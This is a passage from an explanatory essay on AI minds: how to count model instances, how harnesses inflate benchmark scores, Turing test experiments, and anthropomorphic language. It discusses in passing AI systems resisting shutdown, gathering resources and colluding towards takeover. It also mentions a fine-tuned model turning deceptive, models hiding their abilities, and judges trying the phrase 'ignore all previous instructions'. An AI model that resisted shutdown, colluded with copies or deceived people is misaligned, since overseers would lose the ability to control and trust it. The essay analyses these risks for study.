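Suppose a company trains one model. The model's weights are the billions of numbers that training adjusts, and the company can copy them like any other file. The company's instructions give the model three personas: a maths tutor, a legal assistant and a companion called Nora. At noon 1,000 instances are running, each in its own conversation, with 500 as the tutor, 300 as the legal assistant and 200 as Nora. One harness runs all the tutor's conversations and 100 of the legal ones, and deletes everything when a conversation closes. A second harness runs the other 200 legal conversations and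 all of Nora's, and it saves notes and can send email.

| What counts as one mind | Number at noon |
|---|---|
| A set of weights | 1 |
| A harness with the model in it | 2 |
| A persona of the model | 3 |
| A persona in a particular harness | 4 |
| An instance | 1,000 |
| Something that understands, if Searle is right that running a program is not enough | 0 |

The weights are the least convincing candidate. In *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022), the computer scientist Murray Shanahan distinguished the bare model, which only generates likely continuations of a text, from the dialogue system built around it. He thought it at least made sense to ask whether the whole system has beliefs, though he denied that a simple question-answering system does.

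*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023), by Shanahan and two colleagues, suggests describing a language model as playing a character, so that people can use words like "knows" for the character without attributing human traits to the model. In a game of twenty questions, a person who says "I've thought of something" has chosen an object, while the model only gives answers that fit its earlier ones, without having chosen anything. If the user asks for the object at the end and then regenerates that reply, the model may name a different object that fits the answers equally well. A harness with private notes could change this result, because the model could write the object down at the start. Shanahan's *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica* (2024) describes the model as a simulator that generates many possible characters in superposition, meaning that the text so far has not settled which of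 them is speaking.

The philosopher David Chalmers thinks that people who talk to a language model are talking to something. People have sent him hundreds of emails about entities, such as "Aura", that seemed to emerge from their long conversations with a model. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers attributes "quasi-beliefs" and "quasi-desires" to such an entity, which lets him avoid deciding whether it has a mind. A system has a quasi-belief if we can interpret its behaviour as that of something with the belief. This is Dennett's intentional stance without the claim that the beliefs are real. It commits Chalmers to very little, since he allows that a robot vacuum cleaner with a map has a quasi-belief about the size of the flat.

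Chalmers argues that the weights cannot be what has the quasi-beliefs, because they stay the same throughout a conversation and produce very different behaviour in different conversations. He also rules out a particular computer, because a service may process one reply in New York and the next in Texas, and each machine handles many conversations at once. He settles on the thread, a series of processing steps, each of which receives the conversation so far from the step before. By this criterion, our company has 1,000 interlocutors. The online essay *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors* explains the idea with Chalmers's example of the shopping cart on Amazon's website. Many machines take turns running the cart, but a customer can still put a book in it and find the book there later.

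The philosopher Jonathan Birch calls the lasting conversational partner an illusion. He compares the chatbot to a medical practice where the patient sees a different doctor each time, and detailed notes from the last appointment do not turn the new doctor into the old one. The essay argues that this comparison would be fair only if every new doctor had exactly the same brain as the last, because the same weights process every step. The philosopher Derek Parfit held that continuity of memory, intention and character is what matters in survival, whatever the physical means. Anyone who accepts this can count the series of identical doctors as continuous in the way that matters.

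Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, object to Birch on technical grounds. A model stores numbers about each word it processes and uses them when producing later words. In Llama 3 70B, a fairly small model, the prediction made at the 101st word draws on 64,000 links to earlier words (8 links to each of the 100 earlier words in each of 80 layers of processing). Some of what the links carry resembles an intention. Researchers asked Claude, Anthropic's model, for a line to rhyme with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and found that a representation of "rabbit" was active before Claude had written the first word of the new line and then steered the line towards that ending.

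If the service switches to another model after the words "His hunger", the new model cannot use the stored numbers, so it has to process the transcript from the start and may produce a different rhyme. Beckmann and Butlin conclude that such a conversation contains two successive minds, if it contains any. If the company switches 100 of its 1,000 conversations to a newer model halfway through, Chalmers still counts 1,000 interlocutors, while Beckmann and Butlin count 1,100.

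They make a good case that switching models breaks something that changing computers does not. Their case against Birch is weaker. As they themselves explain, when a conversation moves to another computer, the same model normally rebuilds the stored numbers almost exactly from the transcript. So the transcript and the weights together contain whatever carries over, and Birch can still deny that this is enough to make one lasting individual.

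Beckmann and Butlin also take personas seriously, because researchers have found mechanisms behind them. Engineers who trained a model to write insecure code found that it also gave violent and deceptive answers to unrelated questions, as if it had taken on an evil character. Another team had models answer questions in 275 roles, from librarian to ghost. In one model, just four dimensions accounted for 70 per cent of the variation in internal activity between roles. A persona might therefore be one mind that recurs across conversations, which would give our company three minds. *This Is So Claude!* (2026) objects that being able to turn flattery up or down inside a model doesn't show where a mind begins and ends. *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (2026) holds that the mind belongs to the character, which the model only simulates.

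None of these units guarantees a single will. Congdon (2025) points out in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* that a user can tell a helpful assistant to act as a villain, and its quasi-beliefs reverse at once within the same thread. A persona is steadier, but it can still have conflicting aims, since the tutor may be helping two pupils who are competing for the same prize.

Counting the books in a library poses a similar problem, since it may hold 1,000 volumes of only three titles. The librarian counts volumes when buying shelves and titles when compiling the catalogue. For our company, a fault in the weights can affect all 1,000 conversations, so an engineer looking for such a fault should count one system. A user who wants to know who has seen her secrets needs to ask about her own conversation and any notes the harness saved. *How to Count AIs* (2026) raises the question for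 legal liability, using an imaginary AI agent that starts seventeen instances of itself to improve a computer network. Whether a court should count one agent or seventeen depends partly on whether the copies share only the weights, or also the instructions, or the whole conversation up to that point.

### Two scores for one model

The choice of unit also affects test results. GPT-6 Astra's best scores on ARC-AGI-3 were 62.7 per cent with the Standard harness and 99.9 per cent with the Provider Adapter, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The Standard harness treats every company's models alike and carries forward from each step only the notes the model chose to write. The Provider Adapter uses OpenAI's own features, which also preserve the model's hidden reasoning and condense long histories. Reasoning effort, the setting that controls how much the model works through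 before it answers, made far less difference with the adapter than with the Standard harness.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra scored 34 points higher in the adapter with reasoning effort set to none than in the Standard harness at maximum effort, according to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. The article also corrects a widely repeated comparison, which TNW itself had printed, between Astra's 99.9 per cent and the 7.8 per cent scored by an older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had used the adapter, while Sol had used the Standard harness.

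The headline overstates this, though. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had reported in July that the same two features tripled Sol's score. Tripling 7.8 gives about 23, so Sol would still be far behind Astra even if the whole gain carried over. Both the harness and the model contributed to the score, so it measures the two together.

The better score to use depends on the comparison. The Standard harness is fairer between companies, because every model gets the same help. The adapter is arguably fairer between Astra and people, because the roughly 500 members of the public whom ARC Prize tested could remember their thinking from one move to the next and did not have to rely on notes alone. With the adapter, Astra at maximum effort used fewer actions than the median person on 96 per cent of levels. ARC Prize nevertheless believes that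 a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the Standard harness. To choose between the two scores using Chollet's definition of intelligence as efficient learning, one must first decide whether the harness is part of the system.

A similar problem arose over a mathematical proof. Within days of the announcements that Astra had brought AGI, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, the question of whether the equations for fluid flow always have smooth solutions. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that, by OpenAI's account, a more capable internal model had produced the proof, and Astra had put it into a form that a computer can check and verified it. Other mathematicians had not yet examined it. The proof is evidence of what OpenAI's models can do together, but it does not show that Astra could have found it.

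Drexler could reasonably count the two models as parts of one pool, since he attributes general intelligence to the pool as a whole. Someone who follows Hendrycks and colleagues, who score one system on all ten components, could not. If the best result from any model counts, a developer can use other models' results where its flagship model falls short. The combination would be something like Muehlhauser's "Kludge AI", though much more capable.

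### Agents that people build on purpose

Developers do build single AI agents with lasting goals. Drexler concedes in a footnote to his essay that powerful agents are possible, but thinks their value is "surprisingly small" because other arrangements are as capable and easier to control. *Artificial Persons* (2026) describes the usual design for such an agent, an LLM in a harness that helps it plan and reason at length. One open-source harness, OpenClaw, works with models from different companies.

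Such an agent might manage the stock of an online shop. Each morning it reads yesterday's notes, compares the stock with the orders, buys what is missing and writes new notes. It makes sense to say that this agent has one continuing aim, because somebody gave it that aim and the memory to pursue it. But the aim is in the notes and instructions as much as in the model, so the shopkeeper could replace the model and the work would go on. A rival could also run the same model in another harness to take away the shop's customers.

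Such agents can do harm even if they are only playing a role, because the emails they send are real. Shanahan and his colleagues remark that someone tricked into transferring money will not be comforted to learn that the swindler was only a role. *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica* adds that giving an agent a longer life and a lasting memory would narrow the gap between playing a character with desires and having desires.

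### Which arguments about risk need a single agent

Yudkowsky and Bostrom did not assume that a machine would resent people or enjoy power, so it is unfair to accuse them of that kind of anthropomorphism. Drexler's subtler complaint is that they still assumed it would be a continuing individual with aims in the world. That assumption matters more to some arguments than to others.

I. J. Good argued in the 1960s that machines able to design better machines would soon leave human intelligence far behind, in an "intelligence explosion." This requires AI that is good at AI research, but that AI does not have to be an agent. Drexler accepts the possibility and warns that it could arrive sooner than people expect, because nobody has to invent a self-modifying agent first. AI can also cause job losses without being an agent, and a criminal can misuse a program that has no aims.

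Another argument is that a system with almost any long-term goal has reason to avoid being switched off and to gather resources, since both help with most goals. This requires an agent only in the sense of something that plans towards an outcome over time. The agent doesn't have to be conscious or the only one, so if the argument holds for the shop's agent, it holds for the rival's too. It does not apply to a program that translates a page and stops. Drexler supports this limit with Bostrom's own claim that a system of almost any intelligence could have almost any final goal. If so, a highly intelligent system can also have a small goal that ends when the task does.

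The fear that AI will take control of the world comes closest to requiring a single will, because either one agent must become more powerful than everybody else or many must act together. Drexler thinks developers can easily prevent collusion by having different systems check one another. This is less effective if the systems are instances of the same model, because copies with the same weights may fail in the same way without communicating. Observers also cannot always tell from the instances' behavior whether they share a goal. *How to Count AIs* points out that two instances can behave alike while pursuing different goals, or behave differently while pursuing the same one.

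## Language models pass the Turing test (2022 to 2026)

For about seventy years, nobody could check whether a machine that could talk about anything could also do everything else. Language models now let us check. They can discuss almost any subject, and since 2025 some have passed a standard version of the Turing test. How significant a pass is depends partly on why these models sound human.

### Why a language model says "I"

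An LLM learns to predict the next word from text written almost entirely by people, including first-person accounts of their meals, divorces and fears. A model that does this well will therefore produce "I was so nervous I couldn't eat" where a person might have written it, even though the model has never eaten.

After this first stage of training, the model only continues texts. Given "What is the capital of France?", it may go on with "What is the capital of Spain?", because the internet contains many lists of quiz questions. Further training turns it into an assistant. In the method that OpenAI described in 2022 and then used for ChatGPT, people write examples of good replies and the model learns to imitate them. The model then produces several replies to one request, and people rank them. The engineers use the rankings to train a second program that gives each reply a score. If two replies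 score r₁ and r₂, the predicted chance that a person prefers the first is

1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(r₁ − r₂))).

A lead of 2 points corresponds to a chance of 88 per cent. Finally, the engineers adjust the model so that its replies score higher. Since people tend to like polite and attentive replies, the model learns to write as a helpful person would, which includes using the word "I". A company could instead train the model to write "This program has no record of your order", and the model would look up the order just as well.

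Companies usually also train their assistants to say that they are AI. For *Human or Machine?*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) recorded people talking to nine systems that listen and answer in speech. In trial runs the systems kept mentioning that they were assistants, so for some recordings the researchers told the systems to play a friend or a mother and not to reveal what they were. The same model can say "I am an AI" or "I am your mother", depending on its training and instructions, so neither sentence is evidence that it has examined itself.

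### LaMDA

This problem became public in June 2022, when Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer, became known for claiming that the company's conversational model LaMDA was sentient, meaning that it could feel. He had become convinced of this while testing the model for discriminatory language, and he published a transcript that he and a collaborator had edited from several conversations. In the transcript, LaMDA wrote that it was a person and feared being switched off. When Lemoine asked what gave it joy, its answer included spending time with friends and family, though it had neither. Google replied that the evidence did not support his claim, and fired him in July for breaching its confidentiality rules.

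Nitasha Tiku, who reported the story for the *Washington Post*, also asked LaMDA whether it thought of itself as a person. It answered that it was an AI-powered dialogue agent. Lemoine said that she had never treated it like a person, so it thought she wanted a robot. The same explanation fits his own transcript equally well, because he had asked LaMDA whether it wanted more people at Google to know that it was sentient, so its answers about itself were poor evidence either way.

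### Jones and Bergen's experiment

*Evaluation of the Hierarchical Correspondence*, a 2023 review comparing brains with artificial networks, said that ChatGPT and LaMDA seemed to have "either passed or sidestepped" the Turing test. It added that ChatGPT might give itself away by replying too quickly and making too few spelling mistakes.

*Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) reported the first pass in an experiment with all three of Turing's players. In each game a judge chatted on a split screen with two witnesses, one human and one program, and had five minutes to decide which was the human. Messages were limited to 300 characters. The programs delayed their replies according to the length of the messages, so that their speed would not reveal them. The peer-reviewed version, *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, came out in May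 2026 and added a longer test.

Jones and Bergen recruited 126 psychology students at the University of California San Diego, then repeated the study with 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each person played four rounds as judge and four as witness. This produced 1,023 usable games, with a median length of eight messages and 4.2 minutes. Jones and Bergen had preregistered their hypotheses, filing them before collecting the data, so they could not choose ones that happened to fit.

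The three-party version should be harder for a machine than the version with one witness, because the judge can compare two witnesses and knows that exactly one is human. In an earlier study with a single witness, judges took the LLM GPT-4o for human 77 per cent of the time.

The LLMs received one of two sets of instructions. The short version told the model it was in a Turing test and should convince the judge it was human, and gave background such as the rules and recent news. The longer version added a persona, an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. Jones and Bergen had chosen this persona after trying five sets of instructions on seven models. The table gives the share of games in which the judge picked the program as the human.

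| Program | Students | Prolific | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

A judge who cannot tell the program from the person will pick the program as the human half the time. Judges picked GPT-4.5 with the persona significantly more often than the real person, while the overall rate at which they picked Llama 3.1 with the persona did not differ significantly from 50 per cent. Both models passed by Jones and Bergen's criterion that judges should do no better than chance.

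Careless judges would also produce a score near 50 per cent for any program. The experimenters included ELIZA to check for this. Judges picked the human over ELIZA in 77 per cent of games, so most of them were not just guessing.

### What the judges were looking for

GPT-4.5's score rose from 36 to 73 per cent when it received the persona, a description of a shy young person who uses slang. Without the persona, it did not do significantly better than ELIZA, a program that cannot add two numbers. The persona added nothing to GPT-4.5's knowledge of law or mathematics and did not make it more intelligent, so the test does not measure intelligence.

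Jones and Bergen reply that every AI system needs instructions, and that a company could build the persona into the model by further training. This is a good defence of the claim that GPT-4.5 passed, but it does not show that passing takes intelligence. They suggest that the test now measures how humanlike a program seems. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen said that the models won by making mistakes as a person would, rather than by displaying knowledge.

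The judges' questions support this reading. In 61 per cent of games they made small talk about the witness's day or job, and in half they asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences. In 19 per cent they asked directly whether the witness was human, and in only 12 per cent they tested knowledge or reasoning, as Turing's imaginary interrogator had done with a sum and a chess problem. When explaining their verdicts, the judges most often cited the witness's writing style, followed by the flow of the conversation.

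Judges were right most often when they typed something bizarre or tried a trick such as telling the witness to ignore all previous instructions, though these judges may simply have been better at the game. One of the most reliable reasons judges gave for a verdict was that the witness didn't know something any AI would know. Turing expected his machine to make deliberate mistakes in arithmetic, and modern models also have to hide some of what they can do to pass as human.

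Many of the judges who picked ELIZA as the human did so because it seemed too sarcastic or rude to be an AI. They were comparing the witness with their idea of a chatbot as well as their idea of a person. The same program may therefore get a different score as people's idea of a chatbot changes.

Jones and Bergen argue that tricks of style cannot explain the whole result, because a program has to seem more human than half the real people it competes with. This does not follow, because if judges look for slang and typing errors, a program that supplies plenty of both can beat people who write normally. The programs did need more than style, since they had to stay on the subject and answer unexpected questions sensibly, but an ordinary chat does not require the full range of human abilities.

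### Turing's forecast and the objections to the test

Turing forecast that by about 2000 judges would be right at most 70 per cent of the time. In this experiment they were right in only 27 per cent of games against GPT-4.5 with the persona and 64 per cent without it. Without the persona, GPT-4.5 therefore met Turing's forecast but failed the stricter test of Jones and Bergen. ELIZA missed the 70 per cent threshold by only seven points, which shows how modest the forecast was.

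Turing's prediction was about 25 years too early, and he greatly underestimated the memory needed. Llama 3.1 consists of 405 billion numbers. At 16 bits each, they take up about 6.5 × 10¹² bits, some 6,500 times the storage he thought would be enough.

To test whether five minutes was too short, Jones and Bergen ran 396 more games of 15 minutes each, with 205 new participants from Prolific. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so they used GPT-5 with the same persona. Judges picked GPT-5 as the human in 59 per cent of games, Llama 3.1 in 56 per cent and ELIZA in 17 per cent. These results answer that concern, though 15 minutes is still too short to find out whether a witness could learn a job. GPT-5 was stronger than GPT-4.5 in most respects but scored lower than GPT-4.5 had with Prolific judges. The comparison is rough because the games were longer, but it provides no evidence that the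 score rises with general ability.

*The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* (2025) raises a more fundamental objection to Jones and Bergen's earlier work with GPT-4. It argues that, by the logic of the test, a machine should never do better than 50 per cent. The objection is correct if passing means being indistinguishable from a person. Someone who knew that judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human in 73 per cent of games could reverse every verdict and be right 73 per cent of the time, so the program and the people differed in some way that judges noticed but misread. Jones and Bergen answer that real people also vary in how human they seem, and that the people might have done as well if they too had played an introverted 19-year-old. But this concedes that only the program was playing a part. Llama's 56 per cent is better evidence of indistinguishability than GPT-4.5's 73 per cent, which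 is better evidence that a model can deceive people.

The judges in these experiments also had no special training. Jones and Bergen found that a judge's knowledge of LLMs or use of chatbots had no consistent effect on accuracy, but they did not recruit experts, and they suggest testing specialists and rewarding correct verdicts. In Li and colleagues' study of speech, however, the judges most familiar with AI were right 78.8 per cent of the time, against 64.2 per cent for the least familiar.

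### Tests in speech, in Finnish and on paper

Li and colleagues tested nine speech systems, and none came close to passing. They collected 2,968 judgments from 397 people who listened to short recorded conversations. Listeners judged the systems to be human in 7 to 31 per cent of cases, and judged real people to be human in 87 per cent of English recordings and 70 per cent of Chinese ones. The systems were close to people in coherence and in remembering what the other speaker had said. They failed mainly because their rhythm was too regular and they lacked hesitations and audible breaths. Turing chose typed messages to keep such physical differences out of the test, so we can infer as little about intelligence from this failure as from GPT-4.5's success.

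*Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) describes a test in Finland, where the researchers expected the language and culture to make imitation harder. Of the judges' final verdicts in 36 games, 47 per cent were right, 44 per cent were wrong and the rest were undecided. The model met the researchers' preregistered criterion, but 36 games is a small sample. Even if judges could identify the human 60 per cent of the time, a result at least this good for the machine would occur in about one in five such experiments.

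In *Beyond pass or fail*, Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026) asked whether people fail to spot a machine because its text is the same as human text or because they overlook the differences. They collected written answers from people and models to questions about short stories, which came from a psychological test about deception, irony and persuasion. More than 3,800 people took part. Judges saw a human answer and a machine answer about the same story and had to identify either the machine's or the person's. They did better than chance, but worse with GPT-5 than with GPT-4. On a scale where 0 means guessing, their sensitivity fell from 1.36 to 0.77 when they had to find the machine's answer, and from 1.10 to 0.27 when they had to find the person's.

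A simple statistical model that used features such as length, punctuation and typing errors identified the source of the answers with 98 per cent accuracy for GPT-4 and 92.5 per cent for GPT-5. GPT-5 was also a better judge than people, with a sensitivity of about 2. The text therefore contained differences that people mostly missed. These were single written answers, not live chats, so the percentages may not carry over to a Turing test. But the results show that whether a model's writing is indistinguishable from a person's depends on the judge.

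### From fluency to generality

People who infer intelligence from good prose rely on a link that usually holds for human writers. *AI and its consequences for the written word* cites the Swedish poet Esaias Tegnér's saying that what is dimly said is dimly thought. Admirers of language models turn this into "what is clearly said is clearly thought". That does not follow, because a clear sentence could come from no thought at all even if every muddled sentence came from a muddled thought.

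A stronger argument is that predicting text perfectly would require every ability that people use when they write. Computer scientists had long called free conversation "AI-complete", and some now call language "AGI-complete" for this reason. In 2023 Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, gave the example of a detective novel in which the detective is about to name the culprit, and the model has to work out who it is to predict the next word.

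The argument is sound for a perfect predictor, but real models are imperfect, and training reduces their total error across all words. Suppose there are eight suspects and the model gives each an equal chance. Its prediction error is then three bits higher than that of a model that identifies the murderer with certainty. In a novel of 80,000 words, that is less than 0.00004 bits per word. A model can therefore predict most text very well and still be unable to solve the murder. Training does push it towards solving such problems, but only testing it on them can show whether it can solve them.

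In March 2023 Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft published such tests of an early version of GPT-4 in *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) sums up their main evidence as the model's ability to solve new problems in mathematics, coding, medicine and law. Bubeck's team asked the model, for example, how to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail. It proposed laying the eggs on the book in three rows of three and placing the laptop on top. The team also reported failures at tasks that require planning ahead, and acknowledged that the model could not learn from experience.

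This was better evidence than fluent conversation, because a wrong answer about the eggs can be well written. But outsiders could not examine the training data to see how new the problems were. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* notes that responses split much as psychologists have split over whether good results on many human intelligence tests reveal one underlying ability.

That October, Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig, a co-author of the standard AI textbook, went further in *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, published in *Noema* magazine. They argued that the leading models were general in five respects: they could deal with many topics, perform many tasks, handle images and sound as well as text, work in many languages, and learn a new task from instructions or a few examples. They compared these models to ENIAC, completed in 1945, which was slow and unreliable but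 is now recognised as the first general-purpose electronic computer.

The comparison between LLMs and ENIAC works if "general" means the opposite of "narrow", as it did in the title of Goertzel's book. A chess computer is narrow because it cannot even attempt to translate a letter, whereas an LLM can attempt almost any task that someone puts into words. But ENIAC could carry out any calculation that fitted its memory, if slowly, while an LLM can attempt a task and still get it wrong. Anyone who wants "AGI" to mean human-level competence needs to know how often an LLM succeeds.

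### Language and thought in the brain

Neuroscientists have found that language and reasoning depend on largely different parts of the human brain. *Agrammatic but numerate* (2005), by Rosemary Varley and colleagues, describes three people with severe damage to their language areas who could not reliably work out from a sentence who had done what to whom. They could still do arithmetic, including subtraction, where the order of the numbers matters. Evelina Fedorenko and two colleagues reviewed such cases in *Nature* in 2024, along with brain scans in which the language areas respond strongly to sentences but hardly at all to sums or logic puzzles.

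These patients show that people can think without language. The argument from fluency assumes that the reverse, speaking well while reasoning poorly, is impossible. Some people with Williams syndrome, a genetic condition, come close to being counterexamples because they may talk fluently despite a considerable intellectual disability. But their language is also affected to some degree, so this evidence is weaker than the evidence that people can think without language.

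Kyle Mahowald, Anna Ivanova and colleagues applied the distinction to machines in *Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (2024). They separated formal competence, which is knowing the rules and patterns of a language, from functional competence, which is using the language to get something done in the world. They argued that LLMs had nearly mastered formal competence but were patchy at functional competence.

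The findings about the brain explain why fluency is a poor guide to reasoning. Nearly everyone we talk to has both abilities, so we rarely need to tell them apart. The findings do not show that an LLM cannot reason, because a network without separate language areas might handle language and reasoning in the same place. Developers have also trained newer models directly on mathematical and programming problems. To find out how well those models reason, researchers need to give them unfamiliar problems.

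### The argument in *Nature*

Chen, Belkin, Bergen and Danks rely on a range of evidence, not just conversation. (Leon Bergen, their co-author, is not the Benjamin Bergen of the Turing test experiment.) Johnson explains that they look for breadth, meaning ability in several areas such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and depth, meaning strong performance in those areas. They do not require perfection, mastery of every task or a humanlike way of working. Humans cannot control eight arms independently, as an octopus can, but this does not count against human intelligence.

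Passing the Turing test belongs to the lowest of their three tiers, together with basic literacy. Because they put more weight on the expert tier, the weakness of the Turing test does little damage to their case, which runs as follows:

1. Human beings have general intelligence, and we recognise it in one another from conversation and problem-solving, without looking inside anyone's head.
2. The same kind of evidence should count equally for a machine.
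3. LLMs provide such evidence, and often more of it than we ask of an individual person.
4. LLMs therefore have general intelligence too.

Philosophers call this an inference to the best explanation, as when someone sees wet streets and concludes that it has rained.

Chen and colleagues then answer a series of objections. One is that LLMs need far more data than a child, to which they reply that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays as well as one who took a single year. This is true of skill at chess, but it does not answer Chollet, who defines intelligence as the efficiency of learning, so that the faster learner is the more intelligent. Another objection is that LLMs set themselves no goals, to which they reply that the Oracle of Delphi, if it always answered correctly, would count as intelligent even though it spoke only when asked.

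### Which step the critics reject

Maudlin, who brought up the look-up table on Daily Nous, rejects the second step, because knowing that a human brain produced an answer makes intelligence a better explanation of it. *Peirce's revenge on the Chinese Room* discusses a similar worry, that AI systems share none of our biology and may be especially good at producing the right outputs without the ability behind them. The paper considers this objection strongest against claims that a machine is conscious. The objection has some force here too, since GPT-4.5's score in the Turing test depended heavily on playing a part. That is a reason to make the tests more varied and less predictable, but not to ignore a model that keeps doing well in them.

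Alfredo Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*, denies that intelligence is the best explanation of what LLMs do. He argues that we already know how they work. They predict text statistically, and this accounts for their behaviour without supposing that they are intelligent. In his view, to establish AGI, one would have to show that the known mechanism cannot fully explain a system's behaviour.

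That condition is too strong. If neuroscientists one day explained everything people do in terms of neurons, people would fail it too. Turing had noticed that we stop calling something thinking once we can see the causes at work, and Vannacci turns this habit into a rule. Saying that a model predicts text also explains much less than he suggests. It describes what the engineers trained the model to do, but not why one model can solve a certain equation and another cannot. *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* uses the neuroscientist David Marr's distinction between the problem a system solves, the procedure it uses to solve it and the physical parts that carry out the procedure. A system can resemble people in one of these respects and not in the others, and knowing how it was trained doesn't tell us whether it resembles them in any of the three.

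The definition Chen and colleagues give in *Nature* is a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. A look-up table that did them all would meet it, intelligent or not. Maudlin and Vannacci both assume that Chen and colleagues are arguing from behaviour to something behind it, but an argument that keeps to this definition needs no inference about what goes on inside a model, and the critics' points about mechanism don't count against it. Chen and colleagues would still have to show that LLMs can do almost all of these tasks. Olympiad medals and PhD-level problems are only a sample, and although such a sample is good evidence of a person's other abilities, each of a machine's abilities needs its own test. When they go on to say that humans are "no longer alone in the space of general intelligence", they seem to mean more than that LLMs have completed a list of tasks,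 and that claim does require an inference from behaviour to what lies behind it.

Will Conner, another contributor to the Daily Nous discussion, would change the definition. He finds it plausible that general intelligence requires a system to carry knowledge from one domain to another, form new goals in unfamiliar situations and pursue them flexibly. On this view, an oracle might be intelligent without being generally intelligent. He also points out that Stephen Hawking, whom Chen and colleagues compare to a mind without a body, had a body and made his own decisions. Conner is right that the example of the Delphic oracle does not settle whether general intelligence requires these abilities. He adds that if it does, LLMs cannot attain it even in principle, though he does not claim that they lack it. But the requirement alone would not rule them out, because a harness can give a model memory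 and a lasting task, and researchers can test whether the model then adapts its goals.

*Turing cycles*, a blog post, objects to the question in the *Nature* headline. It accuses Chen and colleagues of slipping from "general intelligence" to "AGI", a term that makes readers think of superintelligence or of C-3PO, the robot in *Star Wars*. The post is wrong to suggest that people adopted the term only after marketing had stretched "AI" to cover neural networks, since Legg proposed it in 2001. Its main argument is that human-level intelligence consists of many closely connected abilities, so the answer to the headline's question may be yes in one sense and no in another. The post therefore rejects the assumption, which Chen and colleagues share with many of their critics, that these abilities must add up to a single verdict, but it doesn't dispute the evidence for each ability.

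## How human-like wording changes people's judgement (2021 to 2026)

The complaint that "AGI" makes readers think of C-3PO is about the word's effect on readers. Critics of human terms for software usually claim that the terms misdescribe how the software works, make people trust it more or think it more capable, and shift responsibility from its makers to the machine.

Suppose a bank clerk tells a customer, "The AI decided to refuse your loan." If the program only calculated a score and the bank's managers chose the cut-off, the sentence is inaccurate. To find out whether it also makes the customer think the program is clever, or blame the program instead of the managers, we would have to study the customer rather than the software. People who say their car hates cold mornings describe the car inaccurately, but they don't trust it more or excuse the mechanic as a result. Claims that a description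 is inaccurate, that it makes software seem clever and that it shifts blame therefore each need their own evidence.

### Parrots, hype and fallacy

Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two colleagues published *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* in March 2021, twenty months before ChatGPT. "Stochastic" means governed by chance. They described a language model as a system that haphazardly stitches together pieces of language from its training data, according to how likely they are to combine, "without any reference to meaning". Much of the paper covers other dangers, such as the energy used in training and the prejudices in internet text.

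"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" (2021) argued, as Weizenbaum had, that people supply the meaning they find in a program's output, because readers automatically guess at what a writer knows and intends, even when there is no writer. The paper gives the example of a Palestinian man whom Israeli police arrested in 2017 after Facebook's software translated his Arabic post, "good morning", into Hebrew as "attack them". Because the translation was fluent, the police could not tell from the wording that it was wrong.

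The description of haphazard stitching no longer fits later models. A model that chooses "rabbit" before starting the line that ends with it is planning ahead, and GPT-6 Astra could not have finished unfamiliar games by repeating stored phrases. The claim that models do not grasp meaning is harder to refute, because anyone who agrees with Searle that a program and its output are not enough for understanding can maintain it however well the models perform. The warning about readers has, if anything, become more important, because better prose contains fewer signs that something is wrong.

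The philosopher Adriana Placani argued more broadly in *Anthropomorphism in AI: hype and fallacy* (2024) that human terms are a form of hype because they exaggerate what AI systems can do. They also encourage a fallacy, in which people attribute a human trait to a system and use it to draw moral conclusions about the system's character, moral status, responsibility or trustworthiness. For example, someone might reason that an assistant is loyal and will therefore keep a secret, when the company behind it stores every conversation.

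Whether a description is hype depends on when it is made. Saying that language models could solve difficult mathematical problems was an exaggeration in 2021, but it is true now. Placani's charge of fallacy also needs a limit because, as Dennett argued, describing something in mental terms can help people predict what it will do. *Three frameworks for AI mentality* applies this to ChatGPT, whose answers people can often predict by thinking of it as a helpful, honest assistant. The charge is strongest against moral conclusions, such as the claim that ChatGPT deserves blame for bad advice.

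Researchers use human terms too. *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research* (2025) measured a notable increase in such language over recent years. The paper does not call for a ban, and it acknowledges that comparisons with human thinking inspired real advances, such as chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out intermediate steps. But it argues that researchers compare models with people by default and so may overlook other designs. For instance, writing out the steps in English suits a pupil whose teacher has to read them, but a network might do better by passing on numbers. *Deanthropomorphising NLP*, which examined the claims about LaMDA, found ambiguous human terms in research papers and more explicit ones in journalism. Word counts like these show how authors write, but measuring the effect on readers requires experiments that vary the wording.

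### What the experiments found

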